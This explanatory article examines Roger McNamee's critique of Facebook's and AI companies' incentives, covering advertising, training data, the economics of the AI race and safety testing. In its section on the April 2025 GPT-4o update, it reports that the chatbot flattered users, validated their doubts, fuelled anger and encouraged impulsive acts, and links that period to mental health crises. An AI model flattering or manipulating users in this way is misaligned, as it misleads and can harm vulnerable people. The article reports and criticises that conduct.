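# Roger McNamee's critique of AI companies' incentives and business models

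## McNamee's career and his case against Facebook

Roger McNamee, an American technology investor who once advised Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) companies profit from scale, data and speed, and gain little from safety. He expects most of them to spend more in their race for a monopoly than they will ever earn back. He also believes the industry has shown it cannot govern itself, so governments should make companies prove a product is safe before they sell it.

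McNamee mainly criticizes the makers of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The text, images and other material they learn from are called training data. McNamee developed much of his argument in a dispute with Facebook before any of these chatbots existed, and he treats AI as a repeat of that dispute.

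### From adviser to critic

McNamee became an investment analyst in August 1982, and his employer assigned him to technology. He attributed his career to "blind and dumb luck" in *Regulate Tech — Big Time*, a 2023 interview with the newsletter Old Goats. He co-founded two investment firms, Silver Lake Partners in 1999 and Elevation Partners in 2004, and invested early in both Google and Facebook.

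In 2006 Facebook's chief privacy officer asked McNamee to see Zuckerberg, then 22, who had a $1 billion offer for the company. McNamee advised him to turn it down. In a 2018 television interview, FRONTLINE's *Roger McNamee*, he recalled also steering Sheryl Sandberg, who had helped build Google's advertising business, towards Facebook. She became its chief operating officer in March 2008. McNamee's advisory role ended in 2009. He invested $210 million in the company that year, according to Fortune (2021).

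His doubts began in early 2016, when he noticed misogynistic images spreading from Facebook groups that posed as supporters of the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders. He then learned that someone had used Facebook's tools to collect data on people interested in Black Lives Matter and sold it to police departments, and that housing advertisers could exclude legally protected groups. In Britain's referendum on the European Union, the Leave campaign ran on fear and anger and beat a calmer opponent, and McNamee wondered whether Facebook gave such campaigns a built-in advantage.

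Nine days before the November 2016 US election, McNamee sent Zuckerberg and Sandberg an opinion piece he had drafted for the technology site Recode, instead of publishing it. He later described the exchange in TIME's *I Mentored Mark Zuckerberg. I Loved Facebook. But I Can’t Stay Silent*, an essay adapted from his book. Both quickly replied that the problems he had found were isolated and that the company had already dealt with them, and they referred him to a senior executive, Dan Rose. Rose added that Facebook was a platform, not a media company, a reference to Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. McNamee urged Rose to copy Johnson & Johnson, which pulled Tylenol from every shop in the 1980s after someone poisoned a few bottles. He kept sending examples for three months, according to Bookforum's *We Screwed Up!*, Ava Kofman's review of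 his book, and then gave up on persuading the company from the inside.

McNamee had warned Zuckerberg and Sandberg that bad actors could use the ordinary workings of Facebook to hurt innocent people. That broad claim has held up well, but it was not a prediction of Russian interference. In the FRONTLINE interview, he admitted that in 2016 he had only a nagging suspicion about Russia, with no basis for it, and that he had deliberately kept the draft away from the election. By 2019 he was telling Democracy Now! (2019) that Facebook had treated Russian interference "like a PR problem, not a business issue".

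McNamee took his case against Facebook to Washington in May 2017. He told the writer Anita Felicelli in early 2024 that the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to know about Russia, and that he tried to persuade its members that the problem was Facebook, a tool anybody could use to interfere in an election. By that autumn he was "talking to everybody in Washington". He published essays in USA Today and The Guardian the same year, then a 6,000-word essay in the Washington Monthly in January 2018. Quartz reported that in the Washington Monthly essay he called his influence on Facebook his "proudest accomplishment" before sharply criticizing the company. His book *Zucked: Waking Up to the Facebook Catastrophe* came out in February 2019.

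That May he testified in Ottawa before legislators from about a dozen countries. He told them on the first evening that the technology industry "is not capable of governing itself" (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2019). He urged governments to shut the platforms down, at least for a time.

### How Facebook makes its money

McNamee takes the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor who testified beside him. She uses it to describe the business of collecting data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it for profit. The House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019) records her testimony the following day that such companies compete first for more data, then for more kinds of data, and eventually find that the surest way to predict what people will do is to push them into doing it.

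In McNamee's account, Facebook charges its users nothing, so its customers are the advertisers, and it sells them the users' attention. In its early years, the company cared only about adding members. Once it wanted revenue, McNamee explained in WNYC Studios' *A Former Zuckerberg Mentor Pushes Back*, a one-minute daily visit was no longer enough, because people had to stay long enough to see ads.

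Users supply some of the data through their posts, clicks and likes, but McNamee told the Ottawa hearing that this is a tiny share. Far more comes from watching people elsewhere. For instance, Facebook let its members log in to other websites with their Facebook accounts, which was convenient for them and also let the company see where they went and what they looked at. He says Facebook and Google buy the rest from data brokers, companies that trade in records of purchases, phone locations and even prescriptions.

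The company uses all this to model how the whole population behaves, then matches each person to the patterns it finds, based on what it knows about them. McNamee calls the resulting profile of a person a "data voodoo doll". Suppose people who start reading about cribs and mortgages in the same month often buy a larger car within the year. The company can then show car ads to someone who has started reading about both but has never searched for a car. An advertiser can also upload a list of people it already knows and ask the platform to find others like them.

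McNamee argues that the harm comes from the incentive to keep people on the site, since advertising of this kind earns more the longer they stay. Fear and anger hold attention, so software that learns what keeps each person on the site will learn to show them things that frighten or enrage them, even if nobody intends it. He writes in TIME that from late 2012 Facebook constantly tested small changes and kept whatever raised its numbers, until those numbers "blocked out all other considerations". He does not object to advertising itself, and praises Google's original search ads, which reached people who were already looking for something to buy, as a "virtuous form of advertising".

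McNamee's outline is sound, and much of it matches how Facebook describes its service to advertisers, but some of his details go beyond the evidence. He told the legislators in Ottawa that marketers get "perfect information about every consumer", yet ads for things people have just bought suggest that the information is imperfect. His talk of changing the emotions of two billion people also calls for caution. Facebook ran an experiment on nearly 700,000 users without their consent, as Kofman recounts, and found that gloomier feeds made some of them sadder. But the measured effect was tiny, a difference of about one word in a thousand in what people then wrote.

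### Isolated abuses or a faulty design

McNamee and Rose never settled whether the abuses were isolated or systemic, and the rest of McNamee's case depends on the answer. He reasoned, roughly, that unrelated people had done harm in politics, policing and housing within a single year. They had not broken into anything, and had mostly used features that Facebook built for advertisers and outside developers. Because Facebook made its money from those features, he reasoned, it would keep providing them, and stopping one abuse would not make the next less likely.

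Facebook's size could also explain the abuses. It had 1.7 billion members at the time, and a service that large will host many abuses whatever its business model. No list of cases can show which explanation is right, but internal evidence that managers weighed a known harm against growth could.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed what Lawfare calls "reams of damning internal company documents". The Wall Street Journal published its reporting on them as the Facebook Files. One set concerned a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts, which gave more weight to comments and shares. Staff warned that the change rewarded outrage, and the Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because he feared people would use the site less. This is close to what McNamee had inferred from outside the company. Zuckerberg denied that the company pushes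 angry content for profit and said that advertisers do not want to appear next to it.

Another set concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. Company researchers had told colleagues that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. These statements can both be true, but the survey asked teenagers what they believed the app did to them, which cannot establish what it actually did.

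The documents confirmed that Facebook studied harms, knew of some, and at times put engagement first. They did not establish how large the harms were or how much of them the product caused. McNamee draws stronger conclusions from them. He told Old Goats that every internal study came out "worse than everybody imagined" and that "Instagram was designed to create jealousy in teenage girls". But company research done years after launch is weak evidence of what the designers originally wanted.

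The advertising model also can't explain every harm. Taylor Owen of McGill University told the House of Commons of Canada hearing, much as McNamee did, that the problem was structural and not the work of bad actors. But Owen's list of faulty structures included group messaging, which lets people incite violence out of public view, a harm that doesn't depend on targeted ads or a ranked feed.

### Facebook's reply, and the reviewers'

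Don Reisinger (2019), in *Facebook Investor Targets Social Network in Upcoming Book 'Zucked'*, reported a Facebook spokesperson's response to extracts from the book: McNamee "hasn't been involved with Facebook for a decade". That is correct, and McNamee had conceded to FRONTLINE a year earlier that the business model he attacks took shape after about 2009, when he was no longer involved. This weakens his claims about what Facebook's managers thought. For example, he writes that he can see no evidence that civic responsibility ever came up in the company's internal conversations, but he had no access to those conversations. His absence does little to weaken his account of how the advertising works, which rests on the product itself, or of the 2016 exchange, in which he took part.

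ABC7 News' *Early Facebook investor Roger McNamee discusses new book criticizing social media company* carried a fuller version of the statement, in which the spokesperson also said Facebook had "fundamentally changed how we operate" to protect its users. The company had put more effort into safety, but it still earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, which was what McNamee wanted changed.

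McNamee and his firm "made a fortune" from Facebook, according to the New York Times review that ran in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf*. Heidi Huntington (2019), in *Roger McNamee, Zucked*, observed that he wanted companies to value people over profits and had "very literally profited from the existing business practices". He still owned shares when the book came out, and said so. His profits don't make his description of the business false, and he was arguing against his own financial interest when he called for an end to the company's main source of income. They do help explain why he noticed the problems so late. He told FRONTLINE that while every number was rising it was "easy and convenient to ignore any signal from the outside". He thinks much the same thing happened to Facebook's managers.

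Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, was less forgiving in a Washington Post review that the Press Herald reprinted. In a 2011 talk, McNamee had predicted fifteen years of growing "engagement" and told founders to build on top of Facebook. Morozov found it implausible that an experienced investor did not know what engagement meant. McNamee may have known and thought it harmless; he has said it never occurred to him that anyone would use Facebook as a weapon. Morozov's other objection, to McNamee's proposal that platforms rely on subscriptions, is harder to answer. He argued that a subscription service also gains from collecting data, tailoring itself to each user and keeping people from leaving. If he is right, advertising is only one of several business models that can cause the same harm.

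Huntington also complained that the book never works through what its remedies would mean for free speech. She had grounds, since McNamee writes in the book that Facebook may have to give up its openness to all voices. By the time he went to Ottawa, he was asking mainly for limits on collecting and using data, which raise fewer questions about free speech.

Kofman thought McNamee was too kind to Facebook's leaders. She wrote that he had shown the damage was built into the company's success, but kept hoping that good people would see it and apologise. She identified a real inconsistency. If the incentives cause the damage, the character of the people in charge should matter little, and an apology would change nothing. McNamee has since moved towards her view. In 2024, he described leaders to Felicelli who believe they are "entitled to experiment on the entire population at will".

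### What he carries over to AI

McNamee applied the lesson to LLMs in April 2023, in *There Is Only One Question That Matters with AI*. A few weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technology, had circulated a petition for a six-month pause in large AI experiments. The petition drew on fears that AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. McNamee based his case on nearer harms, such as wrong answers, disinformation, and discrimination in lending, hiring and policing. He argued that a pause would not fix these harms because they come from companies that put returns to shareholders ahead of safety. "We have seen this movie repeatedly," he wrote, giving Facebook as his first example.

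He means that Facebook's business model caused the harm, even when it took the form of accidents or abuse by malicious users. On that view, when a chatbot fails, people should ask what the company gained by building it that way before they treat the failure as a fault to patch or blame the person who misused it. Facebook's incentives came from advertising and attention, so they don't automatically apply to a company that sells chatbot subscriptions. In his essay, McNamee accordingly points to a different incentive: developers could train their models on material written by experts, but few do because text scraped from the web is free.

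## Why he says the incentives favour scale, data and speed over safety

Free text is one item in a longer explanation of why technology companies neglect safety. McNamee has given it piecemeal, in the April 2023 essay and in interviews since, and it comes to four claims:

1. Where no regulation stops them, technology companies do whatever brings their shareholders the highest return.
2. After 2009, cheap capital and plentiful data made it more profitable to exploit users than to make them more productive.
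3. Text scraped from the web costs less than text written by experts, so companies train their models on scraped text.
4. Other people bear most of the harm that a bad product does, so companies release products first and find out later whether they are safe.

If he is right on all four, a company that spends extra time or money on safety loses ground to one that doesn't.

### Shareholders come first

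McNamee wrote in 2023 that technology companies work in a "regulatory vacuum". He told Felicelli that their devotion to shareholders dates from the Reagan years, when chief executives learned that they no longer answered to employees, customers or their communities.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the hardest cases for this claim, because their founders distrusted ordinary companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, but its later history mostly supports McNamee. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, arranged to track how often people used it, and some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week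 had become an important measure of success. That October OpenAI adopted a for-profit structure.

Schneier and Sanders reached a similar view in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They wrote in August 2026 that both companies had been "co-opted by the same market incentives" they were founded to resist. Unlike McNamee, they think the products do a lot of good.

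"Vacuum" is too strong a word, though, as McNamee's own later writing shows. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026) argues that recent hacks, including one of the AI site Hugging Face, broke anti-hacking laws, and that chatbots fail consumer safety standards. In a 2025 podcast, Duran's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, he complained that nobody enforced the old laws against Silicon Valley. So the companies do face some legal risk, and they can also lose customers. Their incentives depend on whether those risks outweigh the gains from moving fast.

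### Cheap money after 2009

McNamee says the industry changed for the worse after the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. Bonds then paid almost nothing, so investors took bigger risks. He told Felicelli that start-ups discovered that "the bigger the story, the bigger the check". With money so cheap, a company could sell at a loss until its competitors were gone, and then raise its prices.

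Computing had also become cheap. He estimates that the cost of launching a first product fell from about $150 million to $10 million once start-ups could rent computers online. Companies could also get data on almost everyone. He told Old Goats that companies no longer had to make people more productive, because they could "just manipulate them and capture value that way". His examples include Uber and Lyft, which he says took advantage of drivers, and DoorDash, which he says did the same to restaurants.

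The dates fit his account only loosely. McNamee acknowledges that Google and Facebook were already very successful by 2009, and he puts the start of cheap rented computing at about 2003. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in late 2015, took them above 2% in 2018, and returned them to near zero only in 2020, whereas he suggests they stayed near zero until 2022. Several things changed at around the same time, and it isn't possible to tell from his account how much of the result came from cheap money.

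The years after 2022 are a bigger problem for his argument. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and took them above 5% in 2023, which should have left much less money for speculative projects. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and spending on AI rose sharply. McNamee told Duran that the industry would have spent $600 billion by the end of 2025.

In early 2024 McNamee told Felicelli that if Microsoft "hadn't bailed out OpenAI", generative AI would have disappeared along with crypto and the metaverse. He later told Duran that Google followed out of "Microsoft envy" and that the profits of the old technology monopolies now pay for AI.

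Big companies did put up a lot of the money. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* lists Microsoft's extended partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and Google's agreement two years later to put another $1 billion into Anthropic. But "bailed out" is a strange way to describe the Microsoft deal, which came two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, already a hit, and nobody can know whether other investors would have provided the money instead.

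McNamee's answer also changes his theory. If monopoly profits can pay for AI when interest rates are at 5%, then a company needs only a backer who will wait years for a profit, even if rates are high. This version of the theory is more plausible, and it can explain both the AI boom and the start-ups of the 2010s.

### What training data costs

McNamee wrote in 2023 that developers take some training text from good sources such as Wikipedia, but much more from sites that don't separate information from disinformation. He argued that "lousy" content gives lousy results. He told Old Goats that the law should require companies to train on "highly valid data", which would cost them far more.

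He now calls the copying "theft", but American courts have so far been less clear. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges sided with AI companies in June 2025 on the basis of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, though one said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

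Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026. It covers roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each. That is far more than a copy costs in a shop, and one of the California judges had already held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. The settlement therefore gives companies a strong reason to stop pirating books but little reason to commission new ones from experts, which would still cost far more than buying a copy.

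McNamee's claim that few developers pay for expert material is out of date. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training after the first stage on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people, including specialists, to write and grade such material, took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Developers use both kinds of data, and they pay for expertise where it improves the product. However, the journalist Karen Hao told the same Duran podcast that OpenAI used Kenyan contract workers, paid only a few dollars an hour, to sort violent and abusive text for a safety filter.

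His forecast about quality has held up poorly too. LLMs still make mistakes that users can't easily spot, but models first trained on scraped text now write large programs and prove new theorems. McNamee concedes in his 2026 essay that they "can do really cool things".

His most sweeping claim is about private data. He told Duran that anyone who uses Microsoft's or Google's office software must assume that some prompt will make an AI repeat their confidential documents to a stranger. Both companies say they don't train their general models on business customers' documents, and McNamee gave no example of such a leak.

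### Advertisements and subscriptions

Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" describes some AI businesses much better than others. It fits Meta, Facebook's parent company, very well. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and is trying to earn more from them to help cover its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that an LLM works out what a user wants from several turns of the conversation, and an auction helps decide which ad appears. OpenAI has also expanded the partnerships that help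 advertisers track an ad's effect, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system picks the ads and another writes the answers, so that a fault in the ad service can't slow down a reply. The separation should also make it harder for advertisers to influence ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI still earns more if people visit more often.

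OpenAI's advertising revenue is small for now. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts it at $1 billion a year and the company's users at more than 1 billion a week, or about a dollar per weekly user. Meta made nearly $50 in advertising per daily user in 2024. OpenAI has plenty of room to increase its ad revenue, but ads don't yet dominate its business as they do Facebook's.

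Subscriptions create different incentives, because the customer pays the same monthly fee for ten questions or a thousand. The company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so long sessions add to its expenses. Schneier and Sanders report that businesses that pay by volume are getting better at using less. But a company that relies on subscriptions still needs people to renew, and they are more likely to do so if they use the chatbot out of habit or see it as a friend.

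OpenAI was trying to build that kind of habit in users before it sold any ads. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, but a count of returning users doesn't distinguish usefulness from dependence. In criticising *Zucked*, Evgeny Morozov argued that subscription services also gain from keeping people hooked. OpenAI's example supports his objection, which weakens McNamee's focus on advertising but strengthens his broader claim about incentives.

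### The "uncontrolled experiment"

McNamee calls it an "uncontrolled experiment" when a company releases a product to the whole population before showing it is safe. One of his examples is Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment, in which he says the company "made 155,000 people sad", although that study was controlled in the scientific sense.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another fewer containing negative words. Each emotional post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed. Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups.

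Each group had about 155,000 people, so McNamee's figure is the size of the group that saw fewer positive posts, not the number of people who became sad. The tiny effect was that this group used about one fewer positive word per thousand words written. The effect size was 0.02 for that drop and 0.001 for the rise in negative words, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt.

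McNamee's criticism is better supported on consent. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of consent and the right to opt out. He added that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research.

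His phrase fits the launch of ChatGPT better than it fits the Facebook study. Hundreds of millions of people started using the chatbot within a few years, and no one set aside a comparison group, which is one reason researchers still struggle to say how much harm chatbots do.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI tests its models before release, so the claim that companies release first and test later also needs correcting. In April 2025, it still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after testing it. That version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

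OpenAI published its own account on 2 May. To shape a model's behaviour, the company has it write answers, scores them by several measures, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the added measure, together with other changes, weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

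The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, the company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block future launches.

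Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that people in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was too flattering as well, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It isn't possible to tell from such cases how often the chatbot was the cause.

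OpenAI's account fits McNamee's theory in one respect. Managers had a number showing that users were happy and only a vague warning that something was wrong, and they relied on the number. But the company also reversed course within days, which did some damage to its reputation, and in August it released GPT-5, which outside experts judged safer. In April, OpenAI chose the wrong thing to measure, and its commercial interest in the result made the problem worse.

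### When it pays to ship early

This example shows how competition can push two companies to release products too soon. The numbers are illustrative and not McNamee's. The companies have equally good chatbots, and each can release now or first spend $5 million on six months of testing. The market is worth $100 million. If they release at the same time, they split it evenly. If only one releases early, it takes $70 million and the other gets $30 million. Each untested chatbot does $40 million of harm to other people. The table shows one company's earnings in millions of dollars, after subtracting any testing costs and compensation.

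| | Rival ships early: ship early | Rival ships early: test first | Rival tests first: ship early | Rival tests first: test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50 | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| Firm pays for all the harm | 10 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Customers prefer a tested product | 50 | 55 | 40 | 45 |

With no liability, each firm earns $25 million more by shipping early than by testing first, whatever its rival does. Both therefore ship early, and together they cause $80 million of harm that $10 million of testing would have prevented. If the law makes each firm pay for more than $25 million of the $40 million of harm it causes, testing becomes the better choice for both. Customers can have the same effect without any law if they care enough about reliability, as in the last row, where a tested product takes $60 million even if it arrives late.

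Liability works less well if it covers only one of the firms, because that firm tests while its rival ships early and takes $70 million. Companies make much the same argument when they say that America can't slow down because of China. McNamee replied in 2023 by asking how "bad answers, disinformation, and civil rights violations" help America compete. He thinks American products win on quality, which assumes that customers behave as they do in the last row.

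Businesses that buy AI for their own work often notice its faults because they pay for the errors, but consumers may not. People in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering chatbot, and some of those harmed most talked to it for hours every day. Liability is better suited to harms like these, but only if courts can establish what caused them. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025.

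Some developers have accepted a commercial disadvantage for the sake of safety anyway. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had the first hit product. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it was less far ahead of publicly available models.

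In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up part of a large gain but probably lost few sales, since most customers don't buy chatbots for hacking. Two weeks later it published the model for anyone to download, and it can't stop people from training it on the removed material.

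## The race for an AI monopoly and whether it can pay

A company that skips testing to win the AI race presumably expects to earn back what it spends. McNamee thinks most of the competitors will be disappointed, for reasons he gave in a September 2025 essay for the Guardian. The essay begins with a total of $717 billion invested in AI over three years.

### Two winners and at least three losers

McNamee says the money went into five or six nearly identical programmes, and that the big technology companies joined in because their old monopolies are ageing and they need new ones. He borrows a rule from Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who wanted each of its businesses to be first or second in its market. If only two firms in a market make good profits, at least three in a race of five will have to write off their investments.

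He had told Duran much the same a few months earlier, saying he expected at least $200 billion of write-offs "in the next year or two", meaning by about mid-2027.

Split evenly among six firms, $717 billion is about $120 billion each. If each firm spent $100 billion, three losers would write off $300 billion, or $600 billion if spending doubled. The higher figure may now be more accurate, because McNamee's more recent estimate works out to $200 billion per firm. In July 2026 he put the total at $1.4 trillion and named seven competitors, according to a post on X reproduced in *Early $GOOGL & $META investor Roger McNamee* (IWB, 2026).

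These sums are upper limits. A company can write off only what it still counts as an asset, and it has already deducted spending on salaries and rented computing from earlier years' profits. A data centre also keeps some value if the programme it was built for fails. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX among the companies with contracts to supply Anthropic with computing. All three are on McNamee's list of competitors, and any of them could lose the race and still earn money by renting computing to a winner.

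Welch's rule was a way to manage a conglomerate, and it often doesn't hold for markets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, all make money from renting out computers. Even if the rule holds, the race can still be a good bet. Suppose five equally strong firms spend $100 billion each, and the two winners each end up with a business worth $1 trillion. Every firm has a 40% chance of winning, worth $400 billion on average, so it makes sense for all five to enter even though three will lose their $100 billion. The group loses money only if each winning business is worth less than $250 billion, or less than $500 billion if spending doubles. McNamee makes a good case that several companies will regret their investments, but to show that the industry can't make money, he also needs to show that the winning businesses will be worth less than the industry spends.

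### Who persuaded whom

McNamee blames OpenAI for starting the race. In a July 2025 CNBC interview, which The Felder Report's *The Big AI Con* (2025) quotes at length, he said AI companies had "spun a tale" and called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a master of this". He compared it to *The Sting*, a film about an elaborate con.

He told Duran that Microsoft then "legitimized" OpenAI, and that Google could have stopped the whole thing in 2022 by pointing out that the technology doesn't work for search. He thinks Google instead followed out of rivalry, and that Meta needs a successor to Facebook. According to The Felder Report, when Meta began offering AI engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, he said it felt like "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

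McNamee is guessing at motives here. Google had an obvious commercial reason to respond to ChatGPT, since people could now ask it questions they would once have typed into Google. Meta can profit from AI that improves its advertising even if nobody pays for its chatbot.

The comparison with a con also doesn't easily explain why customers come back and spend more. Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of that spending may be experimentation that companies later cut back. Prof G Media cites an estimate that corporate spending on AI rose 13-fold from 2025 to 2026, but adds that the story has recently "hit a speed bump".

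### Which revenue counts

Some of the industry's revenue comes from suppliers investing in their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales and the developer gets its chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If investors then value the developer more highly, the chipmaker can also report a gain on its stake. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis that found Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains from outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, largely on paper. Such deals can support a boom for years, but if investors lose confidence, both the sales and the paper gains shrink.

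The better test is to compare what outside customers pay with the industry's costs, though those costs are hard to work out. Much of the $717 billion is capital spending on assets such as data centres and chips, which last for several years, and accountants spread the cost over those years. Comparing the whole sum with one year's sales therefore makes the industry look less viable than it may be.

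Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. The table shows the yearly cost in billions of dollars, assuming that all the investment went into data centres and that the buildings last 20 years.

| Total invested | Equipment lasts 5 years | Equipment lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| $717 billion | 122 | 198 |
| $1.4 trillion | 238 | 387 |

Anthropic and OpenAI together now sell at a rate of roughly $118 billion a year. Before electricity and staff costs, that nearly covers the smallest figure in the table and covers about half of the $238 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI, though it is hard to separate from their other income. So the industry is probably not yet earning back what it spends, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with a single year's sales suggests, and its size depends heavily on how soon the chips become obsolete.

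Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025) reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $3 trillion through 2028 and that the companies' own cash flow will cover about half. Lenders and outside investors would have to supply the rest, which is why McNamee worries about the wider economy as well as the companies' shareholders.

### From "huge promise" to a possible dead end

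McNamee has become more pessimistic about the technology itself. In April 2023 he still saw "huge promise" in AI, but by early 2024 he was telling Felicelli that there was no evidence it was real. In his Guardian essay, he argued that most of the companies would fail financially even if the technology worked. That position is stronger than doubting the technology because a better chatbot doesn't refute it.

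In October 2026, McNamee wrote that LLMs "may be a dead end" because they work by probability, which leaves them with an "unfixable error rate". He still believes AI may one day be transformative. That is a softer position than he took with Duran in 2025, when he ruled out artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) "in our lifetimes".

Errors do add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time, so a product can become useful even if its error rate never reaches zero. The remaining errors matter less when something else can catch them.

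Mathematics is the clearest example. According to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind's AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, in December 2026. A mathematician guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems. Programmers can also test code before they use it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two.

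In medicine, the useful comparison is between AI's errors and doctors' errors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. However, the cases were only simulated, and a patient can't check a diagnosis the way a computer can check a proof.

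McNamee's criticism is strongest where nobody checks an LLM's answers. He told Duran that more than 300 court cases had already involved invented citations, and he thinks LLMs can be useful to experts in their own field. He gave no source for his claim that 95% of use is by people who can't judge the answers.

Impressive results also don't guarantee that businesses get more done. The Felder Report cites a 2025 study in which AI made software developers 19% slower, though they had expected it to save them time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching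 rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan (2026). On this evidence, AI speeds up coding, but much of the gain doesn't reach potential customers.

### Anthropic's accounts

McNamee challenged AI's defenders to explain why business customers apparently don't pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Three days later, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO).

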